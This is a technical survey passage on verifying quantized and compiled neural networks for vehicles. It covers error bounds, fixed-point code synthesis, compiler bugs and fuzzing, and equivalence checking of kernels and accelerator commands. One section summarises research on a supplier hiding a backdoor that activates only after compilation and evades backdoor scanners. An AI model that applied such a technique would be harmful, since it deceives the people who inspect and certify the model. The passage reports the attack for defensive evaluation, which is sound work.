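Even a complete profile would not ensure that a vehicle chip follows it. A chip maker with a closed kernel would have to declare that the kernel conforms and provide evidence, such as exhaustive tests of its rescaling step. If the chip's arithmetic differs from the profile, the maker would have to publish the difference so that a verifier could encode it.

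## When is it enough to verify the idealized network and add an error bound?

Direct verification gives an exact answer, but only for small networks whose rounding rules the verifier knows. Alternatively, a verifier can prove that the idealized network satisfies the property with some margin, and a separate analysis can bound how far the deployed network's outputs deviate from the idealized network's. If the bound is smaller than the margin, the deployed network satisfies the property too. Murray's float32 certificates work this way, and on most of his networks few images lose certification. An 8-bit network rounds much more coarsely, so it needs a larger margin.

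### How much room a classifier needs

Suppose that, for every input in the set, each score of the deployed network lies within d of the idealized network's score. In the worst case, the winning class loses d and a competing class gains d:

deployed margin ≥ idealized margin − 2d

The deployed network therefore keeps the class if the idealized margin exceeds 2d for every competing class and every input in the set. If a verifier has proved a margin of at least 1.2 and d is 0.4, the deployed margin is at least 0.4. If d is 0.7, the lower bound on the deployed margin is −0.2, which does not prove robustness. The deployed network may still be robust, because d is a worst-case error and both scores may err in the same direction.

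The margin has to be strictly greater than 2d, which also rules out ties. For example, the scores 0.242 and 0.240 in the first section both became 61. Rounding to the output scale can move each score by up to 0.00197, so 2d is at least 0.0039, and their margin of 0.002 is too small.

Errors are often biased in one direction. If the error of both scores lies between l and u, the margin only has to exceed u − l, so a shift that all scores share does not make the requirement stricter. The same reasoning applies to outputs that are not class scores. If a steering correction must stay below a limit, the verifier proves that the idealized network's output stays below that limit minus the error bound d.

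### Following the error through the network

The simplest way to bound the error is to compute each network's output range separately and subtract. This ignores how the two outputs are related. If the idealized output lies between 1 and 3 and the deployed output is always 0.1 higher, the ranges are 1 to 3 and 1.1 to 3.1, and subtracting them gives an error between −1.9 and 2.1.

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, follow the difference between the two networks from layer to layer instead. If w is a weight and x an input in the idealized network, and w̃ and x̃ are the values that the integers stand for in the deployed one, then

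w̃x̃ − wx = w̃ × (x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w) × x

The first term is the error that arrives from the previous layer, and the second comes from rounding the weight. A neuron adds these terms over all its inputs, then adds the error of its bias and up to half an output step for requantization. For the neuron from the first section, at inputs of 0.70 and 0.40:

- The inputs are each off by up to half a step, which contributes up to 0.0033.
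- The weight −0.31 became about −0.3112, which contributes 0.0005.
- Rounding the output contributes up to 0.0020.

The bound is 0.0057, about thirty times the actual error of 0.0002. The next layer's bound multiplies this one by that layer's weights and adds its rounding error. For a neuron with a hundred inputs, the bound adds up a hundred such errors as if each had the worst possible sign.

The error then passes through ReLU and clipping. It is unchanged if the neuron is always active in both networks and never clips in the integer one, and it becomes zero if the neuron is always inactive in both. QEBVerif distinguishes 18 combinations of neuron states, because clipping gives the integer neuron more possible states than the idealized one.

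The paper's worked example is a 4-bit network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are the integers 9 and 6, and each can change by up to 3. Subtracting simple interval bounds on the two networks puts the error between −0.354 and 0.330. The joint analysis narrows this to between −0.245 and 0.118. Running both networks on all 49 possible input pairs gives errors between −0.152 and 0.002.

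The remaining looseness comes mostly from the fact that intervals don't record where an error came from. If an input is 0.01 too high, two neurons that read it may both be too high, and a later neuron that subtracts one from the other would cancel the error. Interval analysis adds the two errors instead. QEBVerif's second version writes the bounds as linear expressions in the network's inputs and subtracts these expressions before calculating any numbers, so that shared parts cancel.

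The table gives results for 8-bit MNIST classifiers when each pixel can change by up to 3 brightness levels. The middle columns show the average width of the interval that contains the error in the winning class's score.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Separate ranges | Joint, intervals | Joint, expressions | Time, expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 79,500 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.4 s |
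| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 2.8 s |
| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 | 4.6 s |
| 2 × 512 | 669,700 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 21 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 3.96 million | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 274 s |

If a competing class had the same error interval, the idealized margin would have to exceed the interval's width. A margin of 1.2 would then be enough for the first network but for none of the others. With plain intervals, adding two layers of 100 neurons increases the width from 0.89 to 40.84.

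Every two extra bits make the rounding steps four times finer, but the width shrinks by less than that. On the network with two layers of 512 neurons, the best width falls from 11.11 at 4 bits to 3.99 at 6 bits and 2.39 at 8 bits. Part of the width comes from the approximations the analysis makes for neurons that may or may not fire, not from rounding, and this part grows with the input set. For an 8-bit aircraft collision network, the width was 0.01 when each input could change by up to 3 steps, 5.84 for 13 steps and 209.6 for 26.

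With very few bits, the expressions can give wider bounds than separate ranges. For the 4-bit version of the same aircraft network, they gave a width of 145.7 at a radius of 3, against 0.70 for separate ranges. The large rounding errors grew from layer to layer, whereas the separate ranges stayed narrow because a 4-bit neuron can only output a small range of values.

When the layer-by-layer analysis can't prove a bound, QEBVerif puts both networks into one integer program and uses Gurobi to search for a larger error. In tests on the aircraft network and the four smaller image classifiers, the analysis alone proved 60.19% of the bounds. Adding the solver, with up to an hour per case, settled 85.67%, or 88.59% when the solver also received the error intervals of the hidden neurons. The integer program contains the whole integer network, so computing an exact error bound is unlikely to be easier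 than proving the property directly. Verifying the idealized network and adding an error bound therefore saves work only where the layer-by-layer analysis is good enough.

These results fall short of a robustness proof in two ways. First, the bounds cover only the winning class's score, while the margin condition also needs a bound for every competing class. The fast analysis already computes those bounds, since it produces an interval for each output. Second, QEBVerif calculates in float32, so its bounds, like any other proof, need protection against the verifier's own rounding errors.

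### Generating code to fit an error bound

A developer can also set the largest acceptable deviation first and have a tool choose number formats that stay within it. These tools use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with the binary point at a fixed position. Truncating a number to π fractional bits causes an error of at most 2^−π. Extra fractional bits reduce this error, and extra integer bits prevent overflow.

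*Synthesis of Minimal Error Control Software* (2012) had already applied a similar method to ordinary feedback controllers, using integer programming to find the largest error between a controller in real arithmetic and its best fixed-point version. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) expresses the error limit and the no-overflow requirement as linear constraints on the number of bits. Its experiments covered only small networks because the solver could not handle many constraints.

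In *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) use an integer program to choose a separate fixed-point format for each operation. The exact problem is non-linear and too hard to solve, so their tool, Aster, makes it linear by replacing the difficult parts with safe overestimates. The generated code runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the developer configures. They report that this code needs fewer clock cycles than code from earlier sound tools, and that Aster handles more networks and works much faster, especially on larger ones. Later users found that Aster can't go beyond 32 bits and that its estimates of variable ranges become too loose for deeper networks.

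Other tools measure the ranges by running the network on sample inputs, much as calibration does. An input outside the samples can then cause an overflow, so the error bound is not guaranteed.

### Errors that recur in a control loop

A deviation bound covers one run of the network. In adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, each output changes the car's speed and therefore the next input. A controller that runs 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions in an hour, and adding up the worst error of each would soon give a bound too large to be useful.

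Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, avoid this sum with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. They only have to account for the error in one cycle to get a guarantee for any number of cycles. Their method extends VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced for idealized networks in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are safe in each situation. The envelope's safety proof uses a logic for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. An ordinary verifier then shows that the network always picks an action the envelope allows.

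Their simplest example is a robot in a corridor, at distance p from a wall. It chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds and can only move forward or stand still. The envelope allows any v with T × v ≤ p, which is safe in real arithmetic. But at the wall only v = 0 is allowed, so any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because a robot that can't reverse may creep forward a little in every cycle.

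The remedy is to allow reversing and require T × (v + δ) ≤ p, where δ is the largest error in the velocity. The paper describes this as a game in which a "demon" picks the action and an "angel" picks the error. An envelope is robust if the demon always has an allowed action that is safe whatever error the angel picks.

Then the particular controller has to pass. One that sets

v = 10 − 100 / (p + 10)

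stops exactly at the wall, which leaves no room for error. Replacing the 10 at the start by 9.5 makes it back away from the wall at 0.5. Teuber and colleagues prove this version safe for T = 1 with errors of up to 0.25 in both the velocity and the measured distance. In the worst case at the wall, the sensor reads 0.25, the controller orders a velocity of −0.256, and the error adds 0.25. The robot still moves away, at 0.006.

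The code generator, Daisy, uses this slack to choose how many bits each variable gets. It builds on *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting* (2017). Daisy raises the number of bits for all variables until the error bound is met, then tries to lower it for some of them. A 32-bit version of the robot's controller has an error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶ and takes 68 clock cycles. Because the proof tolerates an error of 0.25, Daisy could use at most 17 bits, which takes 30 cycles.

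#### Adaptive cruise control

The network in the driving example has 256 ReLU neurons and more than 12,000 parameters. It takes the distance and relative speed between two cars and outputs a relative acceleration. The car must not hit the one in front or fall too far behind. An earlier proof showed that the idealized network meets both requirements forever, but the proof's envelope failed the robustness check. The envelope allowed the car to come so close that only full braking could prevent a crash, and it relied on the car braking at exactly that rate, so an error that weakens the braking slightly breaks the proof.

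Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved it robust. Verifying the network against it, allowing an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration, took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.02 minutes for the original property without errors. Generating the code took 1.53 hours. Daisy needed 32 bits to guarantee the bound of 1.0 with a uniform format, and mixing 31-bit and 32-bit variables saved 3.66% of the bits but no clock cycles. The actual error of 32-bit code is probably far smaller than 1.0.

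A second network chooses whether to brake, keep speed or accelerate. The margin condition can't hold for all inputs, because the margin is close to zero where the decision changes. The proof instead allows the action to change wherever every action that could win is safe. With an error of up to 0.01 in each score, any action within 0.02 of the best score could win, so the envelope has to permit all of them. Verification took about a minute with or without the error, and Daisy produced code with 29 to 32 bits in 2.01 hours. Two networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 270 ReLU neurons each, took 19 and 27 minutes to verify with errors and needed 42 bits in a uniform format.

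These guarantees apply to the generated C++ arithmetic and depend on a correct model of how the cars move. Daisy can't handle loops, so a separate step unrolls the network before tuning and restores the loops afterwards. The bound depends on this step leaving the arithmetic unchanged. All the formats are much wider than the 8 bits that vehicle accelerators are built for.

### Choosing between the routes

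Computing an error bound is faster than verifying the quantized network directly. QEBVerif's fast analysis took under five minutes for a network with almost 4 million parameters, while the largest 8-bit classifier that Huang and colleagues verified directly had about 670,000. But a bound that exceeds the margin proves nothing about the quantized network, and the larger network would need margins above 6.2. The idealized network also still has to be verified.

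Verifying the quantized network directly is tighter than verifying the idealized network and adding an error bound. Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons for the direct approach when they introduced QVIP. The available methods for comparing two networks were incomplete, so they could raise false alarms about a robust network. Quantization can also make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust. Three of the same researchers addressed the first problem with QEBVerif, which is complete for the error bound, although the margin condition can still reject a robust network. The margin condition also rejects networks that quantization makes vulnerable. It can't verify networks that quantization makes robust, because no error bound can prove a property that the idealized network lacks.

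A proof about the idealized network remains valid after requantization as long as that network's weights don't change, whereas a direct proof must be redone. To reuse the proof, the developer needs to record the margin that the verifier proved, not just the verdict. A margin of 1.2 then covers every build with d below 0.6, whatever its calibration data or bit width, and each new build needs only a new error bound. This may save less time than it seems to, because code generation took ten times as long as verification in the cruise control example. Quantization-aware training changes the weights, so it requires a new proof in either case.

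One compromise is to verify a real-valued network that already has the rounded weights. The error bound then only has to cover the rounding of inputs and layer outputs. In the small QEBVerif example, with each input changing by up to 1, rounding the weights alone caused an error of up to 0.044, out of a total of 0.067. The proof still holds if the layer outputs are recalibrated, but not if the weights change.

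The error bound also requires less knowledge of the chip than a direct proof, which needs the exact rounding rule or a deliberately widened encoding. For the bound, allowing half a step of error per requantization covers every rule for ties, and allowing a full step covers chips that drop the fraction. An inexact multiplier needs a small extra allowance. Both methods must account for overflow, since a sum that wraps around or clips early can be wrong by far more than any rounding allowance.

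If a chip's output varies between runs, a direct proof covers only the execution it describes, while a deviation bound covers every run if it holds for every order of operations the chip might use. Szász and colleagues found no existing verifier that is sound when floating-point execution varies. They suggest that fixed-point arithmetic with bounded rounding error, as in Aster, could make practical soundness possible.

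Direct verification is better for a small 8-bit network with few inputs and documented arithmetic, such as the collision predictor that Mistry and colleagues checked, and for any network with small margins. The error bound suits controllers in 16-bit or wider formats, networks that a carmaker deploys on several chips, and chips whose kernels are secret but whose maker guarantees a maximum rounding error. Neither method can currently produce a proof for an 8-bit camera network with dozens of layers, because the integer program is too large to solve and the error bounds grow with every layer until they exceed any realistic margin.

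## Do inference compilers change what a network computes?

Inference compilers slightly change the outputs of almost every floating-point network, and sometimes they change an output badly. Direct proofs and error bounds both start from a description of the network's layers, scales and number formats. The compiler then rewrites the graph, so a proof or bound applies to the chip only if the rewritten graph still fits that description.

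### Permitted drift and miscompilation

A correct rewrite gives the same result as the original in exact arithmetic but may round differently. Compiler developers accept this rounding difference, called drift, in exchange for speed. A miscompilation is a rewrite that gives a different result even in exact arithmetic.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of drift. Before compilation, their two-operator network computes

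((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

TVM fuses the operators and precomputes new constants, which leaves 0.1 × x + 0.2 in exact arithmetic. In float64, with x = 1, the original network returns 0.30000000000000004. The compiler computes the new bias as 0.3 − 0.1, which rounds to 0.19999999999999998, and adding 0.1 gives 0.3. Here the compiled network is closer to the idealized one than the original was.

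TVM also provides an example of miscompilation, which Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, reported. One of its passes simplified the integer expression

(⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i) mod z

to (x mod y) mod z, as if dividing by i and then multiplying by i cancelled out. They do not, because integer division drops the remainder. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 5, the original gives 4 and the simplified version gives 2. An error bound that holds for every order of operations can cover drift from reordered sums, but no rounding allowance covers an error like this one.

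Chen and colleagues measured how much compilation changed the outputs of three image classifiers, using TVM, ONNX Runtime and torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in compiler, on a CPU and a GPU. In all 18 combinations of model, compiler and device, the outputs for 100 test images changed but the predicted classes did not. The researchers reported largest differences of between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The lower figures look too small for float32, in which neighboring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The paper gives the differences as logarithms without naming the base. If they are natural logarithms, the largest differences were between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

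The line between the two kinds of change is not always clear. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a program that adds up the outputs of softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers with a sum of 1, and rounds the total down. The compiler replaces the total with 1.0, which is correct in exact arithmetic. In floating point the total can be slightly below 1, in which case the uncompiled program returns 0 and the compiled one returns 1. The paper counts this as a wrong result, but Liu and colleagues treated a very similar case as a false alarm. Rounding can turn even a tiny drift into a difference of a whole step, and every requantization includes rounding.

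### What the compiler's passes do

A compiler rewrites a network in a series of passes. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents many of the known errors, covering 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile return wrong outputs without an error message.

- Operator fusion, as in the first TVM example above, merges neighboring operators into one kernel, which reduces memory traffic. ONNX Runtime also collects scale factors, turning (a × A)(b × B) into (a × b) × (AB). When B was a 1 × 1 matrix, the pass mistook it for a scale factor, and compilation failed.
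- Constant folding computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input. The result can drift if the compiler calculates in a different precision from the chip. The softmax total above is a more aggressive version, which relies on a mathematical identity.
- Layout changes rearrange values in memory. TVM can store the channels of an image in groups of four, so that one instruction processes all four. This does not change any number, but a later operator that expects the old arrangement reads the wrong values. In one torch.compile bug, the generated code looked for the second column of a table one position after the start of the first column instead of after its end.
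- Reassociation regroups sums and products. torch.compile passed the C++ compiler GCC a flag that allows this and other unsafe shortcuts, and the compiled network then rounded differently from the uncompiled one.
- Faster convolution algorithms such as Winograd's calculate different intermediate products, which made the outputs in Jia and Rinard's tests far more sensitive to rounding.
- Precision changes move intermediate values to another format. torch.compile wrongly converted a value to float16 in a network with a matrix product and a tangent, and the output lost much of its precision.
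- Mapping to accelerator instructions replaces each operator with a ready-made kernel or generated code, often after breaking it into simpler operators. When torch.compile broke up an operator that places values on a diagonal, it put a new axis in the wrong position if the user had given that position as a negative number.

Of the 116 bugs, 44 came from transforming operators or generating code for them. Another 39 came from memory handling, including 14 layout conflicts, and 23 from capturing the user's Python program as a graph or reusing an old graph. A vehicle toolchain that starts from a finished ONNX file avoids most bugs of the last kind, but it still has to transform operators and arrange memory.

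A bug's trigger affects how likely testing is to reveal it. Some bugs appear only with an unusual operator setting, such as the negative axis position. A vehicle network's settings are fixed, so such a bug would affect every frame, and comparing the compiled network with the original would probably expose it. Extreme values caused 13 of the 23 code generation bugs, and a bug of this kind may stay hidden until a rare camera frame produces such a value.

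### Bug studies and fuzzing campaigns

Shen and colleagues (2021) studied known bugs in the compilers TVM, Glow and nGraph. According to Li and colleagues, 151 of the 575 bugs (26.3%) led to wrong outputs. The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) reports that crashes and wrong code were the most common symptoms and that most bugs were in the stages that transform the compiler's internal version of the network.

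Later researchers looked for new bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. For a compiler, each input is a whole network. NNSmith, a tool by Liu and colleagues, builds random networks and uses an SMT solver to ensure the operators fit together. It then searches for weights and inputs that avoid infinities and undefined results, which would make comparing outputs meaningless. Without this search, such values occurred in 56.8% of networks with 20 operators.

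NNSmith runs each network in PyTorch and in compiled form. If the outputs differ by more than a tolerance, it can compile the network again with optimization turned off to check whether an optimization caused the difference. In seven months it found 72 bugs, of which 17 produced wrong outputs and 55 caused crashes. Developers had confirmed 58 of them when the paper appeared. The tolerance was set high to avoid counting numerical drift as a bug, so the method can miss small errors.

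In *TorchProbe*, Su, Geng and colleagues (2023) rewrote NNSmith's networks as Python programs that should give the same answer, for example by replacing an operator with a loop, or by changing a value and restoring it before its next use. A difference between the compiled and uncompiled program pointed to a bug. In a month they found 20 bugs in PyTorch's compiler and in Triton, which generates its GPU code. Eight produced wrong outputs, 11 caused crashes, and one kept compilation from finishing. One Triton bug made it evaluate "True < False" as true.

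Li and colleagues then tested how many bugs such tools miss by running five fuzzers, including NNSmith, on versions of PyTorch affected by 77 of their bugs that developers had since fixed. They counted a bug as found if a fuzzer's test failed before the fix and passed after it. Together, the fuzzers found 26 of the 77. Li and colleagues' own tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble past bugs. It found 23 new wrong-output bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, 14 as high priority.

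The most recent campaign, in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis*, found 25 bugs, and maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 19 of them.

| Work | Compilers | How a wrong output was recognized | Wrong outputs | Crashes and other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2021 | TVM, Glow, nGraph | bugs already on record | 151 | 424 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, PyTorch's ONNX exporter | comparison with PyTorch, with a tolerance | 17 | 55 |
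| Su and colleagues, 2023 | PyTorch, Triton | comparison with the uncompiled program | 8 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | PyTorch | confirmation by PyTorch's developers | 23 | not sought |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, 2026 | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | comparison with a reference output | 10 | 15 |

In the four rows that count both crashes and wrong outputs, wrong outputs make up between 24% and 40% of the bugs. They can reach the vehicle, whereas a crash during compilation delays the carmaker.

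### Inputs whose class changes after compilation

Numerical drift from compilation can change a network's decision even without a compiler bug. Chen and colleagues took 100 of the most downloaded networks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and compiled them, unmodified, with torch.compile on a GPU. Starting from ordinary photographs, they searched for images on which a network's two highest scores nearly tie, and checked whether the compiled network chose a different class from the original. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while the class still changed in at least 80% of trials. For 31 of the 100 networks, they found a pattern of remaining pixels that met this threshold.

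The search looked for near ties, much as Jia and Rinard's dimming did, so this figure does not mean that 31% of networks fail on ordinary images. Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring how often compilation changes the result on an ordinary image. For six ordinarily trained classifiers and three compilers, the class stayed the same after compilation on at least 99.94% of the test images. A change on 6 images in 10,000 would mean about one frame a minute for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. But the classifiers were trained on small pictures, some with up to 200 classes, and were often unsure of the answer.

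The researchers also showed that a supplier can exploit drift. They built networks that behaved normally before compilation, and four backdoor scanners found nothing unusual in them. After compilation, ordinary images still received the same class almost every time, but at least 96% of the images with a chosen pattern received the class the researchers had picked. The compilers were official, unmodified versions. The method worked with the same three compilers and, in tests on one small network, with TensorRT and IREE, another open-source compiler. One version of the network responded to the pattern under only one of six combinations of compiler and hardware.

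A carmaker that scans a supplier's ONNX file for backdoors therefore learns little about the compiled network. Testing the compiled version on ordinary images does not help much either, because the backdoor activates only when its trigger pattern is present. Briefly retraining three networks cut the backdoors' success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above the 1% to 10% expected by chance. A sound error bound would be a stronger check in principle, since a network that amplifies tiny rounding differences should get a very large bound and fail certification. Murray's certifier rejected his sabotaged networks for this reason, but Chen and colleagues did not test such a certifier on theirs.

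### Failure rates and vehicle compilers

The bug counts don't measure how often compiled networks give wrong answers, because the studies count only distinct bugs, not how many networks people compiled or how many of those had errors. The counts also depend on how long researchers searched, which operators their tools could generate, and whether users noticed and reported a problem. Wrong outputs are harder to notice than crashes, so they probably make up a larger share of bugs than the bug reports show.

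Random networks can contain combinations that no engineer would design, but some of the bugs affect real users. A month after Liu and colleagues reported that TVM could not import certain matrix products, users ran into the same problem. Li and colleagues cite a language model, OLMo, whose training failed to converge because of a torch.compile bug.

These studies mostly cover open-source compilers, while chip makers often keep theirs closed. The main exception is TensorRT, a closed-source compiler in which Liu and colleagues found ten bugs. In one, TensorRT accepted an invalid model and returned unexpected outputs. The researchers could not measure how much of its code their tests reached or classify four of the bugs. They tested releases that are now several years old on desktop hardware, so the results are weak evidence about the kernels in a car.

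Texas Instruments' compiler is a partial exception because it is a version of TVM, in which Liu and colleagues found 40 bugs. It may share TVM's errors in importing and simplifying networks. The results for generated code are less applicable because six of the eight TVM bugs in the 2026 campaign were in scheduling and code generation for GPUs, which the TDA4's neural accelerator does not use. None of these campaigns tested Horizon's compiler.

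## How can compiled code be proved equivalent to the network?

An equivalence proof can show that the program in a particular car is free of compiler bugs, whereas fuzzing can only find them. The proof establishes that two programs return the same outputs for every input, so whatever a verifier has proved about one also holds for the other.

Suppose a verifier has proved that an integer network N scores "lane marking" above "road" for every input in a set X, and a compiler has turned N into a program C. If C(x) = N(x) for every x in X, then C also scores "lane marking" higher throughout X, so this property doesn't need a separate proof for C. This holds even where the scores for "lane marking" and "road" differ by a single step.

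Compilers often change where they store results, so the equality usually holds only after the results are rearranged. If C stores "road" first and "lane marking" second, the property becomes "the second stored score is higher". Steering software that still reads the first score as "lane marking" would misread the output of a correctly compiled network, so the proof has to specify the rearrangement.

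### Three strategies

Developers can prove a compiler correct once for every program it accepts, or prove each of its rewrite rules separately. They can also leave the compiler unproved and check the output of each run against its input, a method called translation validation.

A verified compiler gives the broadest guarantee. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) names two for array programs, one by Amanda Liu and others and one by Courant and Leroy. Both have proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant Murray used, and both output C or something close to it. The C compiler then has to be trusted, unless it has its own proof, as CompCert does. None of these three compilers covers the instructions of a neural accelerator.

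Proving rules one at a time leaves more of the compiler unproven. Each proof covers a rule as written, but not the code that finds where to apply it, checks its conditions and builds the new graph. The proofs also don't cover what the compiler does without rules, such as allocating memory, and many of the known torch.compile bugs came from memory handling.

Translation validation doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, so it suits closed compilers if their output is readable. The developer must trust the checker and its descriptions of the two languages. Each build needs a new check, which may time out or reject correct code. Some checkers use information from the compiler to simplify the task. Gaonkar and colleagues cite Melchert and colleagues, who check a compiler for a reconfigurable accelerator one small step at a time, and Clément and Cohen, whose checker for the image-processing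 language Halide relies on the compiler's annotations. A carmaker could use methods that need this information only if the compiler's maker cooperated.

### Rewrite rules for tensors of any size

Graph rewrites come early in compilation and are the easiest step to prove. XLA, the compiler behind TensorFlow and JAX, has more than 175 rules for rewriting operations on tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions). *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool named TensorRight has verified 115 of them in full generality. One XLA rule merges two slices, because taking elements 10 to 20 of a list and then elements 2 to 5 of the result gives elements 12 to 15 of the original.

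In *Axon*, Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented TensorRight's method in a tool that generates fast code for Amazon's Trainium accelerator. They represent a tensor as an unknown function from positions to real numbers, and the sizes of its dimensions as unknown whole numbers. An SMT solver has to prove that both sides of a rule produce the same shape and the same value at every position. One proof covers tensors of every size with a given number of dimensions.

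For example, a network may scale each row i of a matrix X by a factor r_i and then multiply by a weight matrix W. Scaling after the multiplication gives the same result:

Σ_k (X_ik × r_i) × W_kj = (Σ_k X_ik × W_kj) × r_i

The solver can't write out a sum of unknown length, so Axon supplies an axiom that a factor can move out of a sum if the factor doesn't depend on the summation index k. Moving these factors out lets the chip compute them and the matrix product at the same time on different units.

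This check took 0.15 seconds with real numbers and 247.75 seconds with the solver's floating-point theory. Kothari and colleagues therefore use real numbers, so the check misses differences in rounding. For example, suppose X = (1.1, 1.1), W = (1, 1) and r = 1.4, with each result rounded to two significant digits. Scaling before adding gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0, while scaling the sum gives 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08, which rounds to 3.1. Axon runs the finished code on random inputs to check that such differences stay within a tolerance, but this doesn't prove that they do for every input.

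Axon uses the same method to choose accelerator instructions. Trainium's matrix instruction multiplies the transpose of its first operand by the second, so the solver confirms that transposing the first operand beforehand gives the ordinary matrix product. The proof relies on a correct description of the instruction, which a compiler developer writes by hand for each chip. Amazon's closed-source compiler then turns Axon's output into the final program, and the proof does not cover that step.

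Jain and colleagues generate the last stage of a compiler automatically from a chip's instruction descriptions. They call the generated stage sound, but they take XLA's rewrite rules as axioms, so the guarantee depends on those rules being correct.

### GPU kernels

A kernel that carries out an operation on a GPU divides the work among hundreds of threads, and its code rarely resembles the operation it implements. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents Volta, a tool that compares an optimized kernel with a simple reference kernel that does the same job. Volta reads both in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs, and needs no information about who or what produced the optimized version.

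Volta first runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for every output. It runs each thread up to a barrier, where threads wait for one another, and records every memory access. If two threads use the same location without a barrier between them and at least one of them writes to it, the result may depend on timing, and Volta reports a data race. Driscoll and colleagues prove that all thread schedules give the same formulas if there are no races or deadlocks. They checked the central lemma in the proof assistant Agda.

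Volta then compares the formulas. For softmax with two scores, x₀ and x₁, a direct kernel computes the first output as

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁)

A faster kernel used in language models subtracts the larger score, M, from each:

e^(x₀ − M) / (e^(x₀ − M) + e^(x₁ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M turns it into the first. The general-purpose solver Z3 failed on the three kernels that needed this step in full, even when Driscoll and colleagues supplied the rule e^x × e^y = e^(x+y). Volta has its own procedure, and Driscoll and colleagues prove that equality is always decidable for sums of terms that each multiply a polynomial by the exponential of a polynomial.

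Volta confirmed equivalence in 26 comparisons, a few of them between a kernel and itself, and each took less than three minutes. They covered matrix products, convolutions, reductions (which combine many values into one) and attention, the main operation in language models. The reductions took milliseconds. A convolution that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds took 46 seconds, although its code had grown from 463 lines to 1,312.

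Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial because they contain data races. These kernels rely on groups of 32 threads running in step, which NVIDIA's platform no longer guarantees. Volta also found five known races in the scientific library OpenMM and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and reported none after the developers fixed them. Verifying the convolution revealed that some threads read past the end of an array. The tests had passed because the code never used those values, and NVIDIA's own checking tool can miss such reads.

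Volta requires the tensor sizes, the number of threads and every memory address to be known in advance. This suits a vehicle network whose input size never changes. But it excludes kernels that branch on the data, such as those that pick the highest-scoring candidates, the step behind NVIDIA's known issue with object detectors. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. It does not verify the translation from PTX to machine code, which must still be trusted.

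### From a layer to accelerator commands

Less of the work is visible in the compiled code for a dedicated accelerator than for a GPU. The processor beside the accelerator writes a few settings to fixed memory addresses, and the last write starts a whole layer. If the compiler gets a setting wrong, the layer computes the wrong result, even if every earlier compiler pass was correct.

Gaonkar and colleagues built Bolt to check this step, and describe it as the first framework to do so for complex layer-sized commands against a formal model of the hardware. The model, an instruction-level abstraction, specifies how each command changes the registers and memory visible to software. Bolt turns this model into an ordinary program with explicit loops, which it can compare with the layer the compiler started from.

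Their hardest case is a linear layer, a matrix product plus a bias, on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator for speech recognition. The original program has 5 loops, while the accelerator's version has 28, nested up to seven deep, because it divides the work among parallel units and moves data between buffers.

#### Aligning the loops

Only 10 of the 28 loops do arithmetic, and the other 18 only move data. Bolt's procedure extracts the 10 as a template, and the user rewrites the original program until its loops match. For example, if the accelerator has 4 processing elements with 16 lanes each, a loop over 64 outputs becomes a loop over the 4 elements with a loop over the 16 lanes inside it. The linear layer took 29 rewriting steps. The rewritten program has 11 loops, 10 that match the hardware and one that only sets values to zero.

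#### Relating the data layouts

The user then states where the accelerator keeps each value of the original program. In the example, output 37 (counting from 0) belongs to lane 5 of element 2, because 2 × 16 + 5 = 37. The relation is

total[37] = accumulator[2][5]

and a general version of it has to hold before and after every pass through the loop. Similar relations connect the weights and inputs to their places in the hardware buffers. If both sides start a pass with equal totals and then add the same product, they finish it with equal totals.

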